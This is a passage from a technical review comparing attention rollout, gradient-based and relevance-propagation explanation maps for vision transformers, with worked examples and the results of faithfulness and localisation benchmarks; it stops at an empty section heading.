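Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, extra learned vectors that correspond to no patch, so that the model can store such information outside the image grid. A rollout map can omit the registers' entries, as it omits the class token's. To examine how four registers behave in DINOv2, Rola found the token in each layer whose removal from the comparison most reduces the layer's Dobrushin coefficient. In about half of the layers, this token was a register or the class token, and the reduction was as large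 as 0.16. In the other layers, it was an ordinary patch, and the reduction was typically about 0.001. One register accounted for most of the register cases in each model, so the four do not contribute equally to mixing. Even with registers, rollout still leaves out the values and the feed-forward layers.

### Repairs that stay with the forward pass

Several methods are meant to restore some of the missing quantities without computing gradients. The simplest, proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020, replaces each attention weight α with the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) is the value vector after the output projection. For a whole layer, the method adds the vectors from all heads before measuring the length, so heads can reinforce or cancel each other. This restores the size of the values and some of the differences between heads.

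They tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model by checking which source word the model drew on for each word it had been given. Using vector lengths instead of attention weights lowered the error rate against human word alignments from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer, and from 68.5% to 60.4% on average across all layers. However, the test covered only text and assessed each layer separately.

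A value vector's length doesn't show which class the vector affects, or whether it raises or lowers that class's score. In the third model of the worked example, value vectors with projections of 1 and −1 could both have length 1, and the corrected scores would then equal the attention weights, 0.7 and 0.3. A long vector may also point in a direction the classifier ignores.

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to all layers of a vision transformer. Its method, TokenTM, multiplies the attention to each token by two factors. One is the length of the transformed vector divided by the length of the original, and the other is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. TokenTM treats a feed-forward network as an attention layer in which every token attends only to itself, so it also includes that network's effect on vector length. The direction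 factor compares a token with its own earlier state, so it cannot show whether the token supports a class. For that, TokenTM also weights attention by class gradients, so it is only partly a forward method.

Wu, Duan and colleagues ran an ablation on ImageNet to measure what the two forward factors, vector length and direction, contribute. Adding both to a version that already used gradients and combined all layers raised the overlap between the maps and the outlines of objects from 58.3% to 60.3%. In a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 16.98 to 16.18, where lower is better. Combining the layers had brought much larger gains, from 33.4% to 58.3% in overlap and from 31.95 to 16.98 in the pixel-removal test. Most of the improvement therefore came from following information through the whole network, which rollout already attempts.

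The Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM) also leaves out the values, but it processes heads separately so that a head with a flat pattern can't dilute one with a distinct peak. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) multiply the attention matrices across layers separately for each head number, giving 12 products for ViT-B/16. In each product, they set every entry to 1 if it exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations, and to 0 otherwise. They then add the filtered maps, weighting each by its head's largest entry before thresholding.

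On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filtered maps correlated more closely with human gaze than rollout did (0.450 against 0.410), and the area under the curve in a pixel-removal test fell from 0.345 to 0.323. On SALICON, a set of everyday scenes where people used a mouse to mark what they looked at, the correlation rose from 0.550 to 0.603, but the removal score barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.323. Filtering evidently made the maps more like human attention, but the evidence that it made them more faithful is weaker.

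RFEM also follows each head number through the whole network, although the model mixes the heads after every attention step. Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their parts of the output projection, would leave the model's scores unchanged, but RFEM would multiply different matrices and could produce a different map.

Another approach is to multiply the attention matrices of fewer layers. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a system where a small device sends only the most relevant patches of an image to a server for classification. Choosing patches by ordinary rollout gave lower accuracy than using last-layer attention, except when the device sent only a small fraction of the patches. Rollout over a selected range of layers did better than both, and it matched or exceeded gradient-weighted attention over the system's main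 operating range. The rows converge less when fewer matrices are multiplied, but the method still omits the same parts of the network as ordinary rollout.

None of these quantities from the forward pass shows which class the visual evidence affects, or whether it counts for or against that class, unless the calculation also includes the classifier. Chefer and colleagues use gradients to bring in the class.

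### The case for using rollout anyway

Rollout is fast. Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.011 seconds per image on ViT-B/16 for rollout and 0.012 seconds for RFEM. The five methods they tested that need a backward pass took between 0.030 and 0.182 seconds. The difference matters for a device that must choose patches before it sends them, or for someone who wants maps of a million images.

Rollout is also stable under small changes to the image. On the building photographs, Ayyar and colleagues' measure of how strongly a map reacts to such changes was 2.34 for rollout and between 3.59 and 13.51 for the methods that use a backward pass. But stability is useful only if the map also carries information about the model, since a fixed bright spot in the centre of every image would be perfectly stable. Rollout's stability also does not extend to retraining. In the age-prediction models of *Interior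 interpretability with attention rollout*, rollout rankings from different training runs had correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80, lower than those of a gradient-based method.

Rollout is computed from the attention matrices the model used, which is a good reason to use it for studying how a model routes information. But replacing the classifier doesn't change the result, so it is hard to accept Jia and colleagues' stronger claim that the result is a "first-order property of the decision itself".

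Abnar and Zuidema wanted a method simple enough for any architecture with self-attention, and offered rollout only as an approximate diagnostic tool for visualisation and debugging. Combining layers does seem worthwhile. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that it markedly improves the faithfulness of attention-based maps, as does adding gradients.

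## How do gradient explanations trace a decision?

The derivative of a class score passes through the attention weights as well as the values, so a gradient map reflects both how the model distributes its attention and what it does with the content it attends to.

### Two routes through attention

Consider a single attention step. Let aⱼ be the weight the class token gives patch j, and sⱼ the amount that patch's value vector would add to the class score at full weight. The score is

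y = Σ aⱼsⱼ

and a small change in the image changes it by

dy = Σ aⱼ dsⱼ + Σ sₖ daₖ

The terms aⱼ dsⱼ form the route through the values, where the weights stay fixed and the content of the patches changes. The terms sₖ daₖ form the route through attention, where the content stays fixed and the weights shift. Since the weights add up to 1, a patch can gain attention only at the expense of others. If zₖ is the scaled query-key score of patch k, the softmax makes the attention route equal to

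Σ aₖ(sₖ − y) dzₖ

More attention to a patch raises the score only if the patch's value is above y, the weighted average of all the values.

In the earlier example, the grass had a weight of 0.665 and a value of 0, the dog's head had a weight of 0.245 and a value of 2, and the score was 0.49. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit raises its patch's value by 0.1 and its query-key score by 0.2. The derivative for such a pixel then depends on where it lies:

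| Pixel in | Through the value | Through attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.0665 | −0.0651 | 0.0014 |
| Head | 0.0245 | 0.0739 | 0.0984 |

The grass receives the most attention, and its pixel has a larger effect through the value than the head's pixel does. A gradient map would still show the grass as almost black, because the pixel's effect through the attention weights nearly cancels its effect through the value. The head would be bright, and three quarters of its brightness would come from the attention weights. The map would not show this split, because it shows only the sum of the two effects at each pixel.

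The attention route depends on both the attention weights and how those weights would change if the pixels changed. Two models with identical attention weights for a photograph can still have different gradient maps, because their weights would change differently.

A full network has these two routes in every head and layer, and the backward pass adds up all their combinations. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split for whole layers. They write a layer's output, apart from a constant, as L(X)X, where the matrix L depends on the input X. The derivative has one part that holds L fixed and another that comes from the change in L. L contains the attention weights for attention, the factor that rescales each token for normalisation, and the factor that multiplies each entry for an activation function. An ordinary linear layer has a fixed L, so its derivative has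 only the first part.

### From sensitivity to contribution

The simplest way to estimate a pixel's contribution from a derivative is to multiply the derivative by the pixel's value. This gives the exact contribution in a linear model, but it can fail in a model whose score levels off. For example, suppose the score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the product is also zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

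Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the derivative along a path from a reference image r to the actual image x:

IG(x) = (x − r) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(r + t(x − r))/∂x dt

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In the example, with r = 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole score. In general, the contributions add up to the image's score minus the reference's score.

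The reference is usually a black image, so a black pixel has x − r = 0 and gets no contribution, even if dark fur identifies the dog. With this reference, the images along the path are darkened copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

### Grad-CAM and its different versions

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, whose internal layers consist of many small images called channels. If Hᵏ is channel k, the map is

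ReLU(Σₖ wₖHᵏ), with wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F_c/∂Hᵏᵢⱼ

The weight wₖ averages the class gradient over all Z positions in the channel, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The map is class-specific because the weights depend on the class. But averaging can cancel opposing effects. If a channel's derivative is 1 on the dog's head and −1 on the grass, its weight is zero and it disappears from the map. *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) points to a later variant, HiResCAM, that instead multiplies the gradient and the channel at each position.

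A vision transformer has no such channels, and researchers have chosen different substitutes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* uses the output of a late attention block and treats each entry of the patch tokens as a channel. Most of the resulting maps for a ViT-B/16 trained on food photographs seemed unrelated to the image. The few good examples came from layers 8 and 10, and the best layer varied between images. The reviewers suspect that tokens in later layers no longer correspond closely to their positions. The final block can't be used in a model that classifies from the class token, because the patch tokens don't affect the classification after the last attention step. Their gradient is therefore zero and the map is blank.

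*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses the attention heads of the last layer as the channels. Leem and Seo use all layers and heads. They multiply the positive part of the gradient by the class token's attention scores and add up the results. In this step, they replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. They do this to remove isolated peaks that the softmax creates in uniform backgrounds.

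The sigmoid keeps the order of the scores but can greatly reduce the differences between them. With only two patches, scores of 5 and 3 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12 under the softmax, and 0.99 and 0.95 under the sigmoid. The map is smoother, but it is no longer based on the weights the model used to mix the patches. Results labelled "Grad-CAM" for a vision transformer can therefore come from quite different calculations.

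### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach and colleagues in 2015, passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. If xⱼ is an input and wⱼᵢ its weight in unit i, the basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₘ xₘwₘᵢ) Rᵢ

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the basis of the method as a conservation principle, under which total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For example, a unit with relevance 2 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another would pass 1.5 and 0.5 back to them.

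Attention breaks the conservation principle, which requires relevance scores to add up to the score being explained, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a score of 2. Multiplying each factor by its derivative gives 2 for the weight and 2 for the value, which add up to twice the score. Chefer and colleagues prove that conservation generally fails for such products. They also found that residual connections preserve the total but can make the individual relevance scores enormous. For example, if the connection adds 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99.

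They correct both problems by rescaling the two parts. In the residual example, the results are 0.503 and 0.497. These numbers are stable, but one part, which cancelled nearly all of the other, now counts as almost half of the support for the class.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, designed new rules for attention, including the softmax. The calculation takes about as long as a single backward pass, and Achtibat and colleagues tested it on vision transformers as well as language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related version with the formula

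R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃F(x)

where ∇̃ is a gradient computed with changed rules at the non-linear steps. In this form, relevance propagation is the product of input and gradient with a modified backward pass.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable in transformers. Layer normalisation gives the same output when a token's vector is multiplied by any positive number, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its formula. For any function with this property, the products of inputs and derivatives add up to zero, however high the score. Treating the normalisation's rescaling factor as fixed during the backward pass avoids this.

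Some of the relevance that reaches a patch token belongs to the vector that encodes its position rather than to the pixels. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also ignored this part, which violates conservation and loses information about how the model uses position.

### Gradient-weighted rollout

Gradient-weighted rollout keeps the matrix product of ordinary rollout but multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. For a model with L layers, the map comes from the class token's row of

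C = Ā_L ⋯ Ā₂Ā₁, with Ā = I + mean over heads of (A ⊙ ∂F_c/∂A)

A single attention step shows why this is class-specific. The derivative of Σ aⱼsⱼ with respect to aⱼ is sⱼ, so the product of weight and gradient is aⱼsⱼ, exactly what the patch contributes to that class. In the earlier example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, ordinary rollout gave the patches 0.35 and 0.15 for all three classes. Gradient weighting separates the classes:

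| Values for the class (P1, P2) | Weight × gradient | Negative parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 |
| 1, −1 | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.7, 0 |

The method combines the attention and gradient approaches. If every gradient were 1, it would reduce to ordinary rollout without the halving, and omitting the halving changes the scale but not the order of the patches. With real gradients, the map also depends on the classifier and all later layers. But because the method differentiates with respect to each layer's computed attention weights, not the queries and keys that produced them, it leaves out how a change in the image would shift attention in that layer.

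The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues replaces the attention matrix A with its relevance R, computed by their version of relevance propagation, and keeps only positive products:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (R ⊙ ∂F_c/∂A)⁺

Both the relevance scores R and the gradient depend on the class. The simpler 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues multiplies the gradient by the attention weights A instead of R, and still removes the negative products before averaging across heads. If one head contributes 0.6 and another −0.4, removing negatives first gives 0.3, while averaging first would give 0.1. In either order, a patch that counts against the class looks the same in the final map as one the model ignores.

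In a deep model, the entries of C are no longer exact contributions. The gradient for a weight in layer 3 already includes the effect of layers 4 to 12, so multiplying by those layers' matrices counts part of that effect twice.

The gradients also reduce the role of repeated mixing. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients typically make the entries of the combined matrix small. If the gradient-weighted entries in each row added up to 0.01, paths that use attention only once would account for about 95% of the total over 12 layers, excluding the identity matrix. In ordinary rollout without the halving, where each row of weights adds up to 1, those paths would account for 0.3%. So although both methods multiply matrices, a gradient-weighted map may be closer to a sum of separate layers than to a trace of information through all of them.

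*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) combines gradient-weighted rollout with integrated gradients. The method scales the attention matrices up from zero, along with the image, and averages the results. Replacing the product of the layers with a sum gave comparable performance, which fits the account above. The method uses 10 steps for each quantity it scales, so scaling the image and the last layer's attention takes 100 evaluations, and scaling the second-to-last layer's attention as well takes 1,000.

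Jo and colleagues found that the 2020 method gives very similar maps for different classes. Their own method, Decision-Aware Attention Propagation, relies more heavily on the gradient. It computes a Grad-CAM score d between 0 and 1 for each patch and sets d to 1 for the class token. In every layer, it adds the identity matrix to the attention weights, multiplies the entry for tokens i and j by dᵢdⱼ, and rescales the rows. On the base-size model, its class sensitivity was 0.259, almost ten times that of the 2020 method.

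This gain comes from applying the Grad-CAM map to the rollout at every layer. A patch with d = 0 gets no weight, whatever the attention matrices contain, so an error in the Grad-CAM map carries over into the result. Any difference between the results for two classes also comes entirely from Grad-CAM, because the attention matrices are the same for both.

### Holding attention fixed

*DAVE* does the opposite and removes part of the gradient. It keeps the part of each layer's derivative computed with the matrix L held fixed and drops the part that comes from the change in L. In the example with grass and a dog's head, this would keep only the column for the value route, where the grass pixel ranks above the head pixel. In the full gradient, the head pixel ranks higher.

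Wróbel and colleagues justify the omission by saying that they want to describe the transformation the model applied to this image, not how that transformation would react to a tiny change, which can be erratic. But holding attention fixed leaves out a patch's influence on where the model attends. If a dog's collar added nothing to the score directly but led the class token to attend to the head, the explanation would assign the collar no contribution.

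The method then averages the results from 50 altered copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees with a little noise added. It rotates each result back before averaging and multiplies the average by the image. Because attention can differ between the copies, averaging brings back some of the model's response to changes in the image. It also suppresses patterns that stay fixed to the patch grid when the image rotates. Wróbel and colleagues accept that these patterns contribute to the model's behaviour but consider them uninformative about individual predictions. A cleaner map may therefore omit part of what the model does.

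LeGrad, a 2025 method that Wróbel and colleagues use for comparison, instead adds up the gradients with respect to the attention matrices without multiplying them by the attention weights. For a single attention step, raw attention shows the weight aⱼ, LeGrad shows the gradient sⱼ, and gradient-weighted rollout shows their product aⱼsⱼ. LeGrad could highlight a patch that receives almost no attention, because more attention to it would raise the score.

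### Saturation and patch edges

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can be close to zero even when the output depends strongly on attention. Suppose the class token gives 0.999 of its attention to a patch with a value of 2, and the other patches have a value of 0. The output is then 1.998, and its derivative with respect to that patch's query-key score is 0.999 × (2 − 1.998), or about 0.002. A gradient map computed through the query-key scores would show almost nothing, although moving all the attention to other patches would reduce the output to zero.

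The final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, has the same problem. If p is the probability of a class, its derivative with respect to that class's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Most methods avoid this by differentiating the class score, or logit, instead of the probability, but this doesn't remove saturation inside the network.

Pixel-level gradients also tend to show the patch grid. A vision transformer applies the same learned projection to every patch, so the pattern of projection weights repeats every 16 pixels in ViT-B/16. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch edge feed into different tokens, and their derivatives can differ sharply even where the picture is smooth. Wróbel and colleagues show examples in which rotating a photograph by 5 degrees, or shifting it by 8 or 20 pixels, changed which features AttnLRP and LeGrad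 highlighted. Methods that assign one value to each patch hide this noise but produce a coarser map.

### The same predictions with different gradient maps

A more basic objection is that a model's predictions do not determine its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) prove this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g(x) to the logits of all classes leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g. For example, if a model has logits of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding ten times the brightness of the sky to both logits does not change these probabilities, but the gradient map for "dog" could now be brightest in the sky.

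Comparing classes removes this ambiguity. The contrastive method in the reproducibility review subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' gradients from the target class's gradient. The weights sum to 1, so the gradient of g cancels exactly. The reviewers tested both gradients on nine networks by changing each pixel very slightly in the gradient's direction. Following the ordinary gradient raised the logit of the correct class, while following the contrastive gradient raised that class's probability and the model's accuracy.

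But contrast is not enough when the data don't vary in some directions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank whose loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every real applicant. All decisions stay the same, but the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the discrimination is barely visible in the explanation.

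Anders and colleagues prove more generally that if realistic inputs vary in only a few of the possible directions, another classifier can match the original on all of those inputs and have almost any gradient map. In experiments with convolutional networks on small images, they trained models whose maps took the shape of the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. When they restricted the gradients to directions in which real images vary, the maps of the original and altered models looked similar again.

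In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already altered three larger convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They trained the networks further with a second objective, such as moving the explanation to the border of every image. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. In VGG19, training the Grad-CAM maps to move to the border succeeded for 89.2% of test images by their criterion, but it moved the plain gradient maps, taken at a late layer, in none of them. Training one kind of map can therefore leave another almost unaffected.

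Heo and colleagues also tested whether one altered network had begun to use different evidence. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original network's map, the original and altered networks responded almost identically. Removing pixels in the order given by the altered network's map had less effect than removing them at random. The altered network apparently still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new explanation was wrong. The test covered only one network and one type of manipulation.

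The manipulation experiments show that a model can predict well while its gradient map is unfaithful. The researchers trained their networks specifically to produce false maps, so the experiments do not show that the maps of ordinary models are misleading. The researchers also did not test vision transformers. Their results are more directly relevant to harmonization, which also trains gradient maps towards a target. Harmonization could therefore improve the match with people without changing the evidence the model uses.

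In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images rather than the model. For each of six explanation methods, they searched for barely visible changes to 100 photographs that would give each one the explanation map of a different picture, so that a photograph of a dog, for example, could have the map of a cat. The predicted classes did not change, and the outputs changed by only about 0.001.

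They attribute the effect to the strong curvature of the network's score, which lets the gradient change direction sharply over a short distance. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image made manipulation harder. These carefully constructed changes are unlikely to occur in an ordinary photograph, so the experiment is evidence that the maps are fragile, not that everyday maps are wrong.

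Gradients can be nearly arbitrary, yet ordinary models often have sensible-looking ones. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also act as an implicit model of what each class looks like. One can interpret a logit as the logarithm of how probable an image is for its class, up to a constant. The gradient then points towards images more typical of the class. A dog's head may be bright on the map because changing it would make the picture more typical of dogs, even if the change would not help tell a dog from a cat.

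Srinivas and Fleuret tested this idea by training an 18-layer convolutional network to bring its implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and, by their measures, more explanatory, while training in the opposite direction made them worse. The network with the improved maps was less accurate than the original, at 72.2% compared with 78.0%. They conjecture that ordinary training produces some of the same alignment by accident.

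## Which maps better identify the image regions a model relies on?

On ordinary vision transformers, gradient-weighted rollout is usually better than plain rollout at identifying the patches that a class score depends on. Plain rollout beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin in some tests and loses to it in others. Few tests include plain input gradients, the maps that harmonization trains, and in those tests the gradients show no clear advantage over rollout.

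### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test, the usual check of faithfulness, has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their value on the map, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with something uninformative, such as black, the image's average colour or a blurred copy.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its probability for the class.
4. Replace the next-ranked ones as well, and continue until nothing of the original image remains.
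5. Average the recorded probabilities, which gives the area under the deletion curve.

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, point out that both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on the values in the map.

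In an invented example, a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for an image with four patches. Map A ranks the patches head, body, grass, sky, and map B ranks them grass, head, body, sky.

| Patches removed | Probability with map A | Probability with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.30 |

Map B scores worse because removing the grass first barely affects the output.

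Some researchers vary the test by recording the model's accuracy over many images instead of its probability for one class. Others also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. With a good map, the output then stays high for as long as possible.

### Overlap with the object is a different test

A localisation test compares the map with a box or outline that marks the object, without running the model again. As with tests of agreement with people, a good score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the object and little else.

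Jia and colleagues ran both kinds of test on one small vision transformer, using photographs of manufactured items with outlined defects. They compared rollout with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's confidence under each. Rollout matched the defects about twice as well as RISE, with an overlap of 0.244 against 0.116, measured as the area shared by the highlighted region and the defect divided by the total area the two cover. But rollout had the worse deletion score, 0.770 against 0.656, which means it was worse at finding what the prediction depended on.

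A single method's maps can also become more faithful to the model while overlapping less with the objects in the image. Su and Luo (2026) introduced BiCAM in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. It weights attention by class gradients and keeps the negative contributions. When they changed a setting so that the attention weights became more even, the faithfulness score rose from 0.463 to 0.490, but overlap with the objects fell from 0.370 to 0.206. They kept the setting with the better overlap.

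Overlap scores also depend on how bright a place must be to count as highlighted. Chefer and colleagues used each map's mean as the cut-off and found an overlap of 62% for their 2020 method and 55% for rollout. Su and Luo set the cut-off halfway between the lowest and highest values, and rollout scored higher, with 36% against 20% for the 2020 method. In their test, 91% of the area that the 2020 method highlighted lay on the object, but this area covered only 22% of the object. The method's maps evidently have a few very bright spots, and a high cut-off removes everything else. The two studies also used different annotations, which may account for part of the reversal.

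### The comparison from 2020

Chefer and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods on a vision transformer. They used a ViT-Base model and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and recorded the area under the accuracy curve:

| Method | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
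| Their 2020 method | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Relevance propagation, last attention layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Relevance propagation to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 |

Rollout scored 14 points better than Grad-CAM and 3 points worse than the 2020 method, so using gradients did not guarantee a more faithful map. When Chefer and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the last layer alone, it still scored 18.01. Most of its improvement over raw attention therefore came from the relevance scores and gradients, and only about one point from combining the layers.

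Wu and colleagues, in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found a similar order with a different measure. They objected that an ordinary deletion test removes low-ranked regions only after almost everything else is gone. Their measure, SaCo, splits the ranked pixels into ten groups and replaces each group separately. For every pair of groups, it checks whether replacing the group with higher map values lowers the model's confidence more. Pairs with larger differences in map values count for more. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a random map scores about 0.

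On ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers, Grad-CAM scored 0.114, rollout 0.245 and Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method 0.390. The researchers also separated the effect of gradients from that of combining layers:

| Attention map | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.184 | 0.378 |
| All layers | 0.245 | 0.456 |

Gradients added about 0.2 in both rows, while combining the layers added 0.06 to 0.08.

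### How much of the advantage comes from knowing the class?

A deletion test usually tracks the probability of one class. Unlike plain rollout, gradient-weighted rollout uses that class to compute its map, so part of the gap between their scores might come from this extra information rather than from a better way of tracing evidence.

Chefer and colleagues' results contain a small sign of this. When they computed their maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, the deletion score improved from 17.03 to 16.04. Rollout could not use the correct class in this way. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map of whatever the model attends to is often close to a map for the class.

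Images with several objects are a harder test for rollout. If its map highlights both a dog and a cat, a deletion test for "dog" removes many cat patches early. Removing them barely lowers the dog's probability, and may raise it if the two classes compete.

Su and Luo tested how well maps identify the image regions ViT-B/16 relies on by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. Their score is the area under the curve when the lowest-ranked patches are zeroed first minus the area when the highest-ranked are zeroed first, so higher is better. They used images with two classes from VOC and COCO, which are collections of everyday scenes.

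| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leem and Seo's attention-guided CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout was 0.07 behind the next method on ImageNet, 0.25 behind on VOC and 0.22 behind on COCO. About three quarters of the VOC gap came from removing the highest-ranked patches first. Rollout had given high ranks to patches that mattered little for the class in question, as one would expect if it mixed the two objects. Su and Luo do not report results for single-class images from VOC or COCO, so other differences between the datasets may also have widened the gap.

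Poolpol and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in their breast MRI study. They made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses. They then ran deletion tests on 116 scans. To remove a patch, they used attention masking, which blocks the other tokens from attending to it, so the test needs no replacement colour. Lower scores are better:

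| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Grad-SAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Random order | – | 0.512 |

Gradient-weighted rollout beat plain rollout by 0.077 when computed for one class, but by only 0.004 when averaged over the classes. Taken at face value, these results mean that about 95% of the advantage came from computing the map for a specific class.

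That figure is probably too high. The averaged versions also used the absolute value of the gradients, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it, whereas the originals had set negative contributions to zero. This change may itself have damaged the maps. Grad-CAM became clearly worse than plain rollout, and its confidence interval overlapped that of a random order. If averaging had removed only the class information, Grad-CAM would probably have ended up near the other class-agnostic maps.

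Grad-SAM and HiResCAM used the same information as gradient-weighted rollout but did no better than plain rollout, so class information alone wasn't enough to improve the maps.

The design also put plain rollout at a disadvantage. The model processes each scan slice by slice, then combines the slices with a second transformer. The gradient methods worked back from the final prediction through both parts, whereas for rollout, Poolpol and colleagues computed a separate map for each slice and weighted it by the second transformer's attention.

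Insertion tests gave similar results. Class-specific gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.621, its averaged version 0.537 and plain rollout 0.565, and the intervals for the last two overlapped. Class information seems to explain most of the class-specific method's advantage in this study, but one moderately accurate model and 116 scans are not enough to establish the exact share.

Whether class information is a confound depends on the purpose of the map. A radiologist who wants to know why the model called a scan malignant needs a map for "malignant", so gradient-weighted rollout is the better choice. But the usual comparison is an unfair test of whether gradients trace evidence more accurately than attention weights do, because plain rollout doesn't use class information.

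### A benchmark of 13 methods

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark of 13 methods on eight models, using 1,000 ImageNet images. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, the only model on which rollout could run:

| Method | Peak falls in the object's box | Change in map after slight image changes | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
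| Plain input gradient | 0.65 | 2.692 | −0.027 | −0.050 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | −0.004 | −0.034 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | −0.001 | 0.013 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | −0.009 | −0.025 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | −0.023 | −0.120 |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image. Higher values are better in every column except the one for change in the map.

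Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods on this model, but it located objects poorly. Its brightest point fell inside the object's box for 64% of the images, and a random point would do so for about 61%, because the boxes cover 59% of the average image.

The faithfulness correlation compares a map's values for random groups of pixels with the change in the model's output when those pixels are altered. Rollout scored close to zero, as did every other method. Averages across all methods and models ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the results for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the standard version of this test cannot rank the methods. One likely reason is that it altered only 224 values at a time, less than half a percent of the image, which may have barely changed the output. Rollout's near-zero score is therefore not evidence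 that it is unfaithful.

Rollout does less well in the last column, which comes from larger cumulative changes. Its score of −0.120 was the lowest of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. However, the differences between methods on this measure were not quite statistically significant after correction (p = 0.055), and that analysis left out rollout.

### An industrial study that favours rollout

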